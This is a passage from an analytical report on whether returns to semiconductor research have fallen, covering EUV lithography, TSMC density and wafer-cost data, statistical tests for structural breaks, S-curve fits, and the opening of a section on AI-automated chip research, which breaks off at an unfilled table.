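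The reply works well against the inference, from the floors alone, that progress is about to stop. It is a weaker defence of an unchanged r, because the earlier one-time gains came on top of a large and steady contribution from shrinking transistors. The textbook figures for 1986–2003 imply that improvements in the underlying technology supplied 72% of the growth in processor speed, in logarithmic terms. In Dally's breakdown, smaller transistors supply only 13%. The two calculations use different methods, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. New design ideas now have to provide most of the progress, rather than supplement the gains from shrinking.

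The recent ideas also speed up fewer programs. A shorter clock cycle sped up nearly every program, while matrix units and 4-bit numbers help only programs that consist of matrix arithmetic and tolerate imprecision. That is no drawback for AI today. But once designers have narrowed a chip to one kind of arithmetic, they have less room to specialise it further. Dally warns against going much further, because new AI models regularly need operations that a more specialised chip could not perform well.

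Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue, because shorter number formats and multiple pieces of silicon may soon bring diminishing returns. If no new improvements replace these, an r of about 4 is the better guide for AI chips. A forecaster who uses 5.2 or more assumes that designers will keep finding improvements as large as the matrix unit about as often as they have since 2006.

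## Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chip manufacturers first sold products printed with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) in 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments. Transistors have kept shrinking since then, but more slowly. The density of logic circuits, the parts of a chip that compute, grew about 13% a year at TSMC between 2018 and 2025, compared with 19–24% a year at Intel between 2004 and 2018. Manufacturers also charge much more for a wafer, the disc of silicon on which they make many chips at once. This looks like a fall in r, but the long delay between the research and its results and the choice of starting year both make the comparison harder.

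### How EUV prints finer patterns

To print a layer of a chip, a machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is

CD = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process. Its physical limit is 0.25, according to ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines.

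The previous generation of machines uses 193-nanometre light. Water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so the smallest feature they can print is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard machines have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of 10 nanometres. In practice they print features of 13 nanometres, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. The wavelength is 14 times shorter, but the aperture is four times smaller, so at the same k₁ the features are only 3.5 times finer.

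Manufacturers had got past the 36-nanometre limit by printing a single layer in several passes. The closest wires on TSMC's 7-nanometre node repeat every 40 nanometres, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, so each wire and each gap is about 20 nanometres wide. A single exposure with 193-nanometre light can't print wires that repeat more closely than about every 71 nanometres, so the manufacturer divides the pattern between masks, printing some of the wires first and the others in the gaps. Each pass adds a mask, an exposure and an etching step, and has to line up precisely with the last. According to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*, EUV can replace three or four passes with one at 7 nanometres, and a 5-nanometre node might need as many as a hundred steps without it.

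EUV soon approached its own limit. Features of 13 nanometres allow wires to repeat every 26 nanometres, and the closest wires on TSMC's 5-nanometre node already repeat every 28. For its first 3-nanometre process, TSMC had to print some layers twice even with EUV. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports that this process had about 25 EUV layers and poor yields. TSMC then relaxed some dimensions in a second version, N3E, and reduced the number of EUV layers to 19.

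Producing the light was the hardest part. A laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of tin, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits EUV. The machine does this 50,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The largest mirrors in the newest machines are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres (trillionths of a metre).

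### Three decades of research

*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, reports that the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented early EUV images to a sceptical audience in 1986. American national laboratories took up the idea soon afterwards. Intel and other chipmakers later paid them to build a prototype, in a programme that Sandia Lab News put at $250 million for 1997–2002. ASML started its own programme in 1997.

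When the American laboratories unveiled their prototype in 2001, Intel expected processors made with EUV to run at up to 10 gigahertz in 2005–2006. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, once predicted volume production in 2006. That year ASML shipped only its first prototypes. It delivered a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production machine in 2013. Samsung sold the first phones with EUV-printed chips in 2019, which Benschop has admitted was 13 years late.

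Much of the delay came from the light source. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV to print 125 wafers an hour, but for years its light sources produced far less. A machine that prints too few wafers is too expensive to use, no matter how fine its patterns are. Benschop adds that chipmakers took another one or two nodes to learn how to use the machines, because masks, light-sensitive coatings and design software all had to change.

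ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised €1.38 billion over five years towards ASML's research on EUV and other new lithography, according to ASML (2012). They also paid €3.85 billion for 23% of the company, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders, so it wasn't research spending. The full cost of EUV was higher, since these sums leave out much of the work by laboratories, suppliers and chipmakers.

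### What the delay does to estimates of r

The standard formula treats research as if it took effect immediately. EUV research added to measured effort from the 1980s but barely improved the chips on sale until 2019. Ignoring this delay makes estimates of r too low before 2019 and too high afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true r is 5 and λ is 1. An industry has accumulated 1,000 units of research and adds 80 a year. For the first ten years, 20 of those 80 units go each year to a new printing method that isn't ready until the end of year 10. Its 200 units then take effect all at once, and all later research takes effect immediately.

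| Invented example | Research done | Research in effect | Improvement in chips | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 1,000 to 1,800 | 1,000 to 1,600 | 10.5-fold | 4.0 |
| Years 11–15 | 1,800 to 2,200 | 1,600 to 2,200 | 4.9-fold | 7.9 |
| All 15 years | 1,000 to 2,200 | 1,000 to 2,200 | 51.5-fold | 5.0 |

Someone who split this record at year 10 would conclude that r had doubled, although it never changed.

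The real EUV programme was much smaller relative to the industry than the delayed project in the example. ASML's €6 billion comes to about €350 million a year, roughly 3% of the $12 billion that Intel alone spent on research in 2015. If that project took 2 units a year instead of 20, the two estimates would be 4.9 and 5.3. The distortion would be larger if EUV produced more progress than its share of spending suggests. It would also be larger if much other chip research has a similar delay, which seems likely but is hard to measure.

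The error from EUV, whatever its size, should make r look too high after 2019, so the delay can't explain the slow progress since then.

### Density since 2018

TSMC's published claims are a poor guide to density. TSMC said that its 5-nanometre node had up to 1.84 times the logic density of its 7-nanometre node. Angstronomics measured the transistors on microscope images of an Apple processor and found 1.52 times the density. TSMC had compared two layouts of a processor core, and the size of such a layout depends on how fast designers want the core to run. The average density of Apple's first 5-nanometre chip also fits the lower figure.

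The table uses one formula throughout, based on the dimensions of two standard circuits. The first three densities come from Angstronomics and the last from a contributor to a SemiWiki forum. Most of the production dates come from AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*.

| TSMC node | Volume production | Million transistors per mm² | Gain | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (N7) | Mid-2018 | 91 | – | – |
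| 5 nm (N5) | Mid-2020 | 138 | 1.52× | 21% |
| 3 nm (N3E) | Mid-2023 | 215 | 1.56× | 14% |
| 2 nm (N2) | Late 2025 | 237 | 1.10× | 4% |

TSMC printed its original 7-nanometre node without EUV and introduced EUV in the N7+ variant. The 2-nanometre figure is the least certain because it depends on reported dimensions. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* gives TSMC's own figure as a gain of up to 1.2 times. Using that figure would raise growth in the last step to 8% a year and growth since 2018 from 13% to 14%.

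No competitor has done better. The analysis firm TechInsights, which uses a different formula, puts TSMC's 2-nanometre node at 313 million transistors per square millimetre, Intel's 18A at 238 million and Samsung's equivalent at 231 million (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*).

The density of whole chips has risen less than that of their logic. Patel and Ahmad found that a cell of SRAM, the memory built into processors, is exactly the same size on N3E as on the 5-nanometre node. A chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits therefore became only 1.3 times denser, and the 2-nanometre node makes it another 1.15 times denser. Together, these gains amount to about 7% a year from 2020 to 2025.

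If yearly research spending grew 4% to 15% after 2018, cumulative effort grew by about 5–7% a year. Dividing the growth in logic density by these rates gives an r of 1.8 to 2.8, compared with 3.5 to 4.4 for Intel's density between 2004 and 2018.

### Has cost per transistor stopped falling?

When each node doubled density, the cost of a transistor fell by 20–30% a year, according to James's *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. All sides of the dispute agree that this pace is over, but they disagree about whether the cost is still falling slightly, has levelled off or is rising.

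Or-Bach, who runs a company developing three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that it had stayed flat across nodes since then. Patel and Ahmad estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than a 5-nanometre wafer and held up to 56% more transistors, so a dollar bought up to about 15% more transistors. They called this the weakest gain from any major node in over fifty years, and estimated no gain for a typical mix of circuits.

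Reports disagree on the price of 2-nanometre wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* put it above $30,000, about twice the price of a 5-nanometre wafer. A later report, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025), put it 10–20% above the price of a 3-nanometre wafer. The next table shows the transistor price each figure implies.

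| Step | Wafer price | Logic only | Typical mix of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm to N3E | +35% | –13% | +4% |
| N3E to 2 nm, lower report | +10–20% | –8% to 0% | –4% to +4% |
| N3E to 2 nm, higher report | +50% | +25% | +30% |

The lower report is more believable. Scotten Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, recalls that TechInsights customers had also expected 3-nanometre wafers to cost $20,000–25,000. TSMC's accounts later showed that large buyers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000. Jones expects the average price of a 2-nanometre wafer to be below $30,000.

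Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, makes the strongest claim that the cost per transistor is rising. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nanometres and about $11 at A16, the node TSMC plans for AI chips after its 2-nanometre generation. Part of this increase is specific to large chips, which are more likely to contain a defect. He also estimates that a given production capacity costs about 1.8 times as much to build for A16 as for 5 nanometres. But TSMC's figures imply that a typical A16 chip will be about 1.6 times as dense, so the cost of building capacity rises by only about 10% per transistor. Most of the doubling must come from defects and running costs. Outsiders can't easily check these, and A16 is not due in volume until 2027.

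The price of transistors already on sale has probably been roughly flat since 2020, with a small decline for chips that are mostly logic. FLOP/$ may still be rising, because buyers benefit from faster transistors even if each one costs the same. TSMC says that N2P, an improved version of its 2-nanometre node, is 18% faster than N3E at the same power.

### High-aperture EUV

The next generation of machines, high-NA EUV, raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and prints features of 8 nanometres instead of 13. According to ASML (2026), by September 2026 Intel was using these machines in volume production to print some layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors. Intel had processed over a million wafers on them, including wafers for tests and research. Intel reported that the layers performed at least as well as those printed on standard EUV machines.

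TSMC doesn't plan to use high-NA for any node through 2029. Its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, called the machines "very, very expensive" in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). TSMC has bought some for research. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that only cost was keeping them out of production, TrendForce reported. The optics also print only half the usual area from a standard mask, so manufacturers must either print a large chip in two parts and join them or switch to larger masks. This is a particular drawback for AI chips, many of which are close to the maximum printable size.

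High-NA arrived much closer to schedule than the first EUV machines did. In 2022 ASML expected volume use in 2025, but the company with the densest chips will not benefit from this research in its products before 2030. The research already counts as effort, so it makes r look slightly too low today, which partly offsets the upward error from the earlier EUV programme.

### From research to equipment

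EUV machines sell for more than $120 million each, and customers were using 127 of the latest generation by the end of 2021. At that price, chipmakers paid over $15 billion for them, about twice what ASML spent developing EUV. The machines are only part of the cost of a factory. A leading chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, while TSMC announced an investment of about $17 billion for the first three phases of its 5-nanometre site. Equipment accounts for about 80% of a factory's initial cost. Bajarin puts the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for 5 nanometres and $28–30 billion for TSMC's newest nodes.

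None of this spending counts as research effort. More expensive equipment doesn't change r for density, but it lowers r for FLOP/$ even if researchers are as productive as ever, because chipmakers pass on the cost.

From 5 to 2 nanometres, logic density grew by about 11% a year, based on TSMC's figure for the last gain. Wafer prices grew by about 8% a year, based on the lower reported price for 2-nanometre wafers, so transistors per dollar grew by only about 3% a year. If cumulative effort grew by 6% a year, r is 1.9 for density and about 0.6 for transistors per dollar. The gap comes entirely from the rise in wafer prices, part of which may be profit. The value of r for FLOP/$ is higher than 0.6 because transistors also became faster and designs improved.

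Equipment belongs in a separate term for capital, not in research effort, because a second EUV machine lets a factory print more wafers but adds no knowledge that the next generation of chips can build on. A forecaster who uses r alone assumes that the cost of putting a discovery into production will keep changing as it did in the past.

### Whether the years since 2019 show a change in r

Slower growth in research can't explain the drop in density growth after 2018. Even if research spending hadn't grown at all since then, cumulative effort would still have grown by about 4.2% a year, because each year adds to the total. In that case, r for density would be 3.0 to 3.3. For r to have stayed at 3.5, the bottom of the earlier range, spending would have had to fall, which is very unlikely given the rising investment in chips.

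Starting in 2018 understates r, however, because TSMC had just made a large advance. TSMC puts the logic density of its 7-nanometre node at three times that of its 16-nanometre node, which entered volume production in 2015. From 2015 to 2025, density grew by about 20% a year, which with effort growth of 5.4% gives an r of 3.7, within the earlier range. But starting in 2015 overstates r, since TSMC was still catching up with Intel. There have been only three new generations since 2018, so moving the starting point by one generation changes whether r appears to have fallen.

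The small gain at 2 nanometres could also be temporary, because TSMC introduced a new type of transistor at that node, with a gate that wraps all the way round the channel. Angstronomics notes that TSMC's previous change of transistor, at 16 nanometres, also brought little extra density, and that the tripling came after it. TSMC's plans don't include a similar increase this time. It expects its A14 node to increase logic density by 1.23 times in 2028, and TSMC (2026) announced a further 6% reduction in area for 2029. Together these would increase density by about 7% a year from the start of 2-nanometre production.

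The record since 2019 therefore makes a lower r for density likely, but it isn't enough to establish a new value. It is weaker evidence about FLOP/$, which also depends on chip design and prices. If TSMC keeps to its plans, density will have grown by about 17% a year between 2015 and 2029, even including the jump to 7 nanometres. For r to stay at 3.7, cumulative effort would have to have grown by only 4.5% a year. It would have grown faster than that if yearly spending had risen by 4% a year.

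## Whether one constant value fits the record

A constant r explains nearly half of the slowdown in FLOP/$ after 2008. A lower r has to explain the rest, unless the estimates of progress or effort are badly wrong. It is much harder to say whether r dropped once or has been declining all along, because both paths would have led to almost the same chips by 2018. (Growth rates are continuously compounded unless a source gives only a percentage, and λ is 1 unless stated otherwise.)

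### Four models

When λ is 1, the standard model relates growth in the technology, g_A, to growth in cumulative research effort, g_R:

g_A = r · g_R

The four models make different assumptions about r:

- Constant r: r is the same in every year, so FLOP/$ slows only if growth in cumulative effort slows.
- A step down: r equals r₁ before year T and a lower value, r₂, afterwards. An analyst can fix T in advance, for example at 2005 because Dennard scaling ended around then, or estimate it from the data.
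- A steady decline: r(t) = r₀ · e^(−δt), so r falls by the same percentage each year. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a variant in which r falls as FLOP/$ rises.
- A series of S-curves: each method of improving chips starts slowly, speeds up and then approaches a ceiling of its own.

The usual formula for a series of S-curves adds up the contributions of the methods:

A(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−sᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

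Here Kᵢ is the ceiling of method i, τᵢ is the year in which the method reaches half its ceiling, and sᵢ sets how fast it improves. While one method dominates, the technology grows at the rate s(1 − A/K), which falls towards zero as A approaches K. If effort keeps growing steadily, r also falls towards zero, then recovers when the next method takes over.

The table shows what each model implies for the years after 2005 if cumulative effort grows by 5.4% a year. The first three rows use Davidson's estimates of r.

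| Model | r after 2005 | Growth in FLOP/$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant r, at its 1970–2008 value | 7.1 | 38% a year |
| Step down | 4.3 | 23% a year |
| Steady decline of 2.1% a year | 5.1 in 2005, 3.9 in 2018 | 27% in 2005, 21% in 2018 |
| Series of S-curves | Near zero at a ceiling, high when a new method takes over | Bursts and pauses |

FLOP/$ grew by 23% a year between 2008 and 2018. The step and steady-decline models match this figure only because their parameters come from it.

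### How much of the slowdown a constant r explains

In Davidson's figures, growth in FLOP/$ fell from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% afterwards, while growth in cumulative effort fell from 8.5% to 5.4%. Since g_A is the product of r and g_R, the logarithm of the slowdown is the sum of two parts:

ln(61/23) = ln(8.5/5.4) + ln(r₁/r₂)

The left side is 0.98. Slower growth in effort accounts for 0.45 and the fall in r for 0.52 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). So 47% of the slowdown would have happened even if r had stayed the same.

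Logarithms are useful here because a split in percentage points depends on the order of the two changes. Slower effort accounts for about 23 of the 38 points if effort slows first, but only about 14 if r falls first.

The split also depends on how one measures effort. As earlier sections explained, Davidson's series may overstate growth in effort because researchers' wages may have risen faster than prices and their average ability may have fallen. The next table subtracts 1 percentage point a year from that growth for wages, and then another 1.2 for ability. The last row shows the effect of a lower λ.

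| Assumption | Due to slower effort | Due to lower r | Effort's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's figures | 0.45 | 0.52 | 47% |
| Adjusted for wages | 0.53 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Adjusted for wages and ability | 0.68 | 0.30 | 69% |
| λ = 0.5, simplified effort series | 0.27 | 0.71 | 28% |

In the simplified series, effort grows by 10% a year until 2000 and by 4% a year afterwards, close to Davidson's early and recent rates. At λ = 1, effort accounts for 0.43 of the slowdown in this series, almost the same as in Davidson's figures. At λ = 0.5, a year's contribution to progress depends on the square root of its effort, so the contribution grows by 5% a year until 2000 and by 2% afterwards, and the recent slowdown in spending matters less.

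Effort could explain the whole slowdown only if Davidson's figures overstated growth in cumulative effort by 3.5 percentage points a year in both periods, well above the 2.2 points in the table. The constant value of r would then be about 12 rather than five.

A sudden slowdown is harder to attribute to effort than a gradual one, because the growth rate of cumulative effort changes slowly. In the simplified series, cumulative effort grows by 8.8% a year from 2000 to 2005 and by 6.8% a year over the next decade. With a constant r, the 59% growth in throughput per dollar that Coyle and Hampton found for 2000–2005 should have fallen to about 45%, but it fell to 25%. Slower growth in effort explains only about a third of that drop, though the starting rate comes from just five years of data.

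### What a test for a break needs

A test for a structural break asks whether separate lines before and after some date fit the data better than a single line, by more than chance would explain. For r, the line relates the logarithm of FLOP/$ to the logarithm of cumulative effort, and its slope is r. The simplest version, the Chow test, uses the statistic

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, and S₂ is the sum with two lines. Each line has k parameters, and n is the number of observations. The denominator measures how far the data scatter around the two lines, so a large F means the improvement in fit is large compared with that scatter.

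Davidson's general series has only three readings of FLOP/$. Fitting two separate lines takes four parameters, a level and a slope for each, so n − 2k is −1 and the statistic can't be computed. Making the lines meet in 2008 doesn't help, because a line with one bend passes exactly through any three points and leaves no scatter for judging whether the bend is real.

In practice, a test needs many more observations. The break-finding software described in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) requires at least 20 for the Chow test and at least 10 for the Bai–Perron test, which allows for several breaks at unknown dates. For the Bai–Perron test, each segment must also contain at least 15% of the data by default. These are rules of thumb, but a yearly series from 1970 to 2018 would easily meet them.

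The Chow test is valid only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every year and keeps the one with the largest F will often find a large value by chance. Tests for a break at an unknown date use this maximum as their statistic, as *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) explains, and compare it with a stricter threshold. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) calls such thresholds more "honest" because they account for the search.

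For chips, the end of Dennard scaling gives a break date that doesn't come from the FLOP/$ data. But the scaling ended gradually, between about 2001 and 2007, so an analyst who tries each of those years is still searching for a break and needs the stricter threshold. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of these methods, recommends testing whether any break exists before counting or dating breaks.

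Even a significant result may not distinguish a step from a steady decline. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* notes that tests designed to detect gradual change also detect sudden change. An analyst would have to fit both models and compare them.

No one appears to have published a formal break test of the returns to chip research. Economists tested quarterly microprocessor prices from 1987 to 2004 and found breaks in 1994 and 2001. But prices also depend on profit margins, which rose after 2001. A break in prices, or even in FLOP/$, isn't necessarily a break in r, because research effort may have changed too.

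*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. This is compatible with a fall in r for chips, because the study covers all of manufacturing and measures how much a producer's own research raises its productivity, rather than how much an industry's total research raises FLOP/$. The study uses detailed Census data, and similar data on chip companies might help test whether r has changed, since comparing many companies in each year provides variation that a single industry-wide series lacks.

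### Steps at chosen dates

Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, divided the record into three periods and tried to explain why they differed. The performance of Intel's processors grew by 28.4% a year from 1971 to 1989, by 50.2% from 1990 to 2000 and by 22.9% from 2001 to 2008. Pillai chose the dates rather than estimating them.

In Pillai's model, new manufacturing equipment raises a processor's performance by making transistors smaller, which makes them faster and lets more of them fit on a chip. If performance grows as the number of transistors to the power α, reducing a transistor's length by 1% raises performance by about 1 + 2α percent. α measures how well designers use the extra transistors.

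Pillai estimates that α fell from 0.78 in the 1990s to 0.14 after 2000, which halves the gain from each reduction in length, from 2.56% to 1.28%. Intel continued to adopt new equipment about every two years, so almost the entire slowdown came from less productive use of transistors, which Pillai attributes to the switch to multicore designs. This agrees with the evidence in earlier sections that r held up better after 2005 for density than for FLOP/$. But these results are only indirect evidence about r, because the model does not measure research effort, and keeping new equipment on schedule may have required more and more research.

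The estimates also rest on few observations. Intel adopted 14 generations of equipment between 1971 and 2008, which gives 13 intervals across all three periods.

According to Davidson, growth in yearly research spending declined gradually over the decades, so the acceleration in performance in 1990 implies that r for performance went up. Of the four models, the one with several steps and the series of S-curves allow for such an increase, but a constant r and a steady decline do not. FLOP/$ may have behaved differently, but Davidson's series has no data points between 1970 and 2008 to check this against.

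### Why smooth trends make r hard to estimate

More frequent data would make a break test possible. Even then, almost any other quantity that rose smoothly over the same period would fit the progress data about as well as effort does, because progress and effort have both risen fairly smoothly for decades. The resulting r would depend on how fast that quantity grew.

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating r:

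| Method | How it works | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Naive ratio | Divides growth in the technology by growth in effort | Steady growth in both |
| Linear regression | Relates the growth rate to the levels of technology and effort, all in logarithms | Frequent data, with progress in every interval |
| Maximum likelihood | Adds random variation to the standard model and finds the exponents that make the record most probable | Many observations and a suitable model of the variation |
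| Bayesian inference | Starts with a range of plausible exponents and narrows it using the data | A reasonable starting range |

The regression makes the problem with smooth trends easy to see. It takes the logarithm of both sides of the standard equation:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I

If A and I both grow exponentially, ln A and ln I are straight lines over time. Raising λ then has the same effect as lowering β proportionately, so many pairs of values fit equally well. The data can still determine the ratio λ/β, because only one ratio keeps the growth rate of A constant. An analyst can estimate the exponents separately only by observing how quickly progress responded when effort departed from its trend.

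If ln A and ln I have a correlation of ρ, then n observations count as only about n(1 − ρ²) for estimating the exponents separately. In Bloom and colleagues' data on productivity and research in the whole US economy, the correlation is 0.974. As Erdil and colleagues point out, this reduces 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three.

A worked example of maximum likelihood uses the same data. It estimates β at 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.3, with a standard error of 0.8. The ratio λ/β gives an r of about 0.25, but its standard error is effectively infinite because the data are compatible with values of λ and β close to zero. Requiring λ to be positive reduces the standard error of r to 0.056, or about 22% of the estimate.

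If yearly data on chips gave r with the same 22% error, the error would still be too large to detect a fall like the one in Davidson's table. Estimating r separately for each half of the record would raise the error of each estimate to about 31%, and a 40% fall between them would be little more than one standard error. The real error for chips is probably smaller, because chip technology has advanced more steadily than US productivity, which fell in some years.

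A more basic problem is that measured research effort may not improve the fit at all. Erdil and colleagues compared their model of US productivity with one in which λ is zero, so that research effort has no influence on progress. They could not reject the simpler model (p = 0.13). They report that this often happens with other measures of effort, and they advise against using such a measure for predictions until it passes this test.

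Davidson's three readings of FLOP/$ cannot show that research improves chips, because a model with λ = 0 and a β of about 0.09 reproduces all three exactly without any data on research. Steady 35% growth in transistor counts cannot show it either, because an even simpler model, with both exponents at zero, reproduces that growth. The good reasons to believe that research improves chips come from knowledge of how companies develop them.

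Erdil and colleagues had better data for computer chess, with about 255 readings of the efficiency of the program Stockfish. They measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Effort varied much less smoothly than in the national data, and the model with λ = 0 fitted significantly worse (p = 0.004). Under full automation, progress would accelerate if r were above 1. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4, but maximum likelihood gives a better estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

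Bayesian inference suits the FLOP/$ record best of the four methods because the record is so thin. Erdil and colleagues did not apply it to chips, but their results for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, suggest how wide the range might be. From a single average growth rate for about two decades, they obtained a median r of 3.5, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 6.9. A range that wide around Davidson's 4.3 for 2008–2018 would include both five and seven.

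### S-curves in transistor density

Transistor density has the longer and more complete record. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel produced each year between 1959 and 2013 and compared three descriptions of the trend. They scored each with the AICc, where lower is better; a closer fit lowers the score and extra parameters raise it.

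| Description | Main features | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods of exponential growth | Density doubles every 17 months at first, and every 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two S-curves | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | Midpoints from 1966 to 2008 | −46 |

The gaps look decisive, since by the usual interpretation a difference of 14 means that the data support two S-curves about 1,100 times as strongly as exponential growth. In the six-curve version, density rose at least tenfold in about six years each time, then hardly changed for at least three years.

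The exponential model failed partly because new process nodes came at a faster pace from the 1990s onwards, which doesn't suggest falling returns. The model's doubling time of 33 months is growth of 25% a year, and every chip since 1999 was denser than this trend predicted.

Six S-curves may also follow the data too closely. Each curve has three parameters, so together they use 18 to fit at most 55 yearly values. Before fitting the curves, Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm to find bursts of growth followed by plateaus, and the AICc does not penalise that search. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting but argue that taking the starting values directly from the data reduces it. Some of the plateaus may just be the intervals between Intel's product generations.

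Later chips provide a better test. The last S-curve has a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, and its fitted parameters predict that growth in density would slow from 23% a year in 2008 to about 4% in 2013. Instead, Intel halved the area of a transistor with its 14-nanometre node in 2014, and by 2018 TSMC's 7-nanometre node had reached 91 million per square millimetre. The TSMC figure is for logic circuits and the ceiling is for whole processors, but this difference is too small to explain a ninefold gap.

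Burg and Ausubel can answer that a new S-curve had begun, since they wrote that one was due. But if another curve can always be added, the model has no firm ceiling and fits a slowdown or a recovery equally well after the fact. They also fitted a larger S-curve to the midpoints of the six small ones and concluded that density would level off after one or two more bursts. They call this larger fit speculative, and it rests on only six points.

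The study has no data on research effort, so it doesn't show how much research each increase in density required. Dividing the fitted growth rates by 5.4% gives an r for density of 4.3 in 2008 and 0.8 in 2013. Anyone forecasting from the 2013 value would have expected very little from the next node, just before density doubled. If chips improve in S-curves, an r estimated over a few years depends mostly on where on the curve those years fall.

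### What the data can reject

The FLOP/$ data are strong evidence against an r of 1 or less between 2008 and 2018. With an r of 1, FLOP/$ would have risen only 1.7-fold in that decade, but it rose about tenfold. The evidence against a constant r is weaker. Davidson's figures and Coyle and Hampton's separate data both make one unlikely for FLOP/$, but it can't be rejected statistically because nobody knows how large the measurement errors are.

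For density, the data don't rule out a constant r, although the slower growth since 2018 makes a lower value likely.

The data cannot distinguish a step from a steady decline. Suppose both models start from Davidson's reading of FLOP/$ in 2008 and reach the same value in 2018. Under the steady decline, FLOP/$ grows faster at first and slower later, so in 2013 it is about 6% higher than under the step. The readings of FLOP/$ aren't that precise, and prices of individual chips vary by more than 6%.

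The models' predictions diverge further after 2018. If cumulative effort grew by 5% a year, FLOP/$ in 2026 would be about a third higher with a step to 4.3 than with a steady decline. That gap should be measurable, but only with good data on research spending, because a steady decline with cumulative effort growing by 6% a year would produce the same FLOP/$ in 2026 as a step with 5% growth. Plausible assumptions about recent spending put that growth anywhere from 4.9% to 7.2% a year.

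## Extrapolating the historical value to AI-driven chip research

Whether r is 4 or 7 affects how quickly AI-driven chip research would accelerate, but not whether it would. Only values close to 1, such as some of those implied by processor speed, could change that. For an r between 4 and 7, a forecast depends more on how fast research effort grows, how well extra researchers work in parallel, and how much improvement physics still allows. (Growth rates are continuously compounded and λ is 1 unless stated otherwise.)

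### Faster growth in research effort

Even before AI does much of the research, companies and governments may spend far more on chip research once they see what advanced AI is worth. Davidson guesses in the *Takeoff speeds report* that yearly spending could then grow by 17% a year, not counting the AI systems that might do some of the work. This spending grew by about 10% a year in the industry's early decades and by about 4% a year recently.

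If cumulative effort also grew by 17% a year, FLOP/$ would grow at r times that rate:

| r | Growth in FLOP/$ | Doubling time | Growth ten years after spending speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 73% | 11 months | 51% |
| 5.2 | 88% | 9 months | 61% |
| 7.1 | 121% | 7 months | 84% |

The last column is more realistic, because cumulative effort responds slowly to a rise in spending. The column assumes that annual research starts at 5% of the accumulated total and grows by 17% a year, so after ten years cumulative effort is growing by only about 12% a year. Davidson also expects a delay of more than ten years, though a sudden jump in spending would shorten it.

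Growth in effort is at least as uncertain as r. Davidson's guess of 17% a year is based on precedents such as American defence research, which grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research spending, which grew by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 8% or above 35%. With r at 5.2, those two rates give long-run FLOP/$ growth of 42% and 182% a year, a wider range than in the table. The model also caps spending at 3% of world output, about 35 times its level in the early 2020s, which it would reach after about 20 years of 17% growth.

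### How much research AI has to automate

Once AI does some of the research itself, better chips add to research effort, and progress can accelerate without further growth in spending. Suppose that AI does a share a of the research tasks and humans do the rest. If human effort H stays constant and the two kinds of work combine multiplicatively, total effort is

I = H^(1−a) · (cA)^a

Substituting this into the standard model makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(aλ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as chips improve if aλ is larger than β, or

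a > 1/r

The same threshold applies in the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues when AI automates only hardware research. Above it, growth is explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The table gives the threshold for several values of r. It also shows how long chips would take to improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, if the first doubling took one year in every case.

| r | Threshold | Ten doublings, 30% automated | Ten doublings, fully automated |
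|---|---|---|---|
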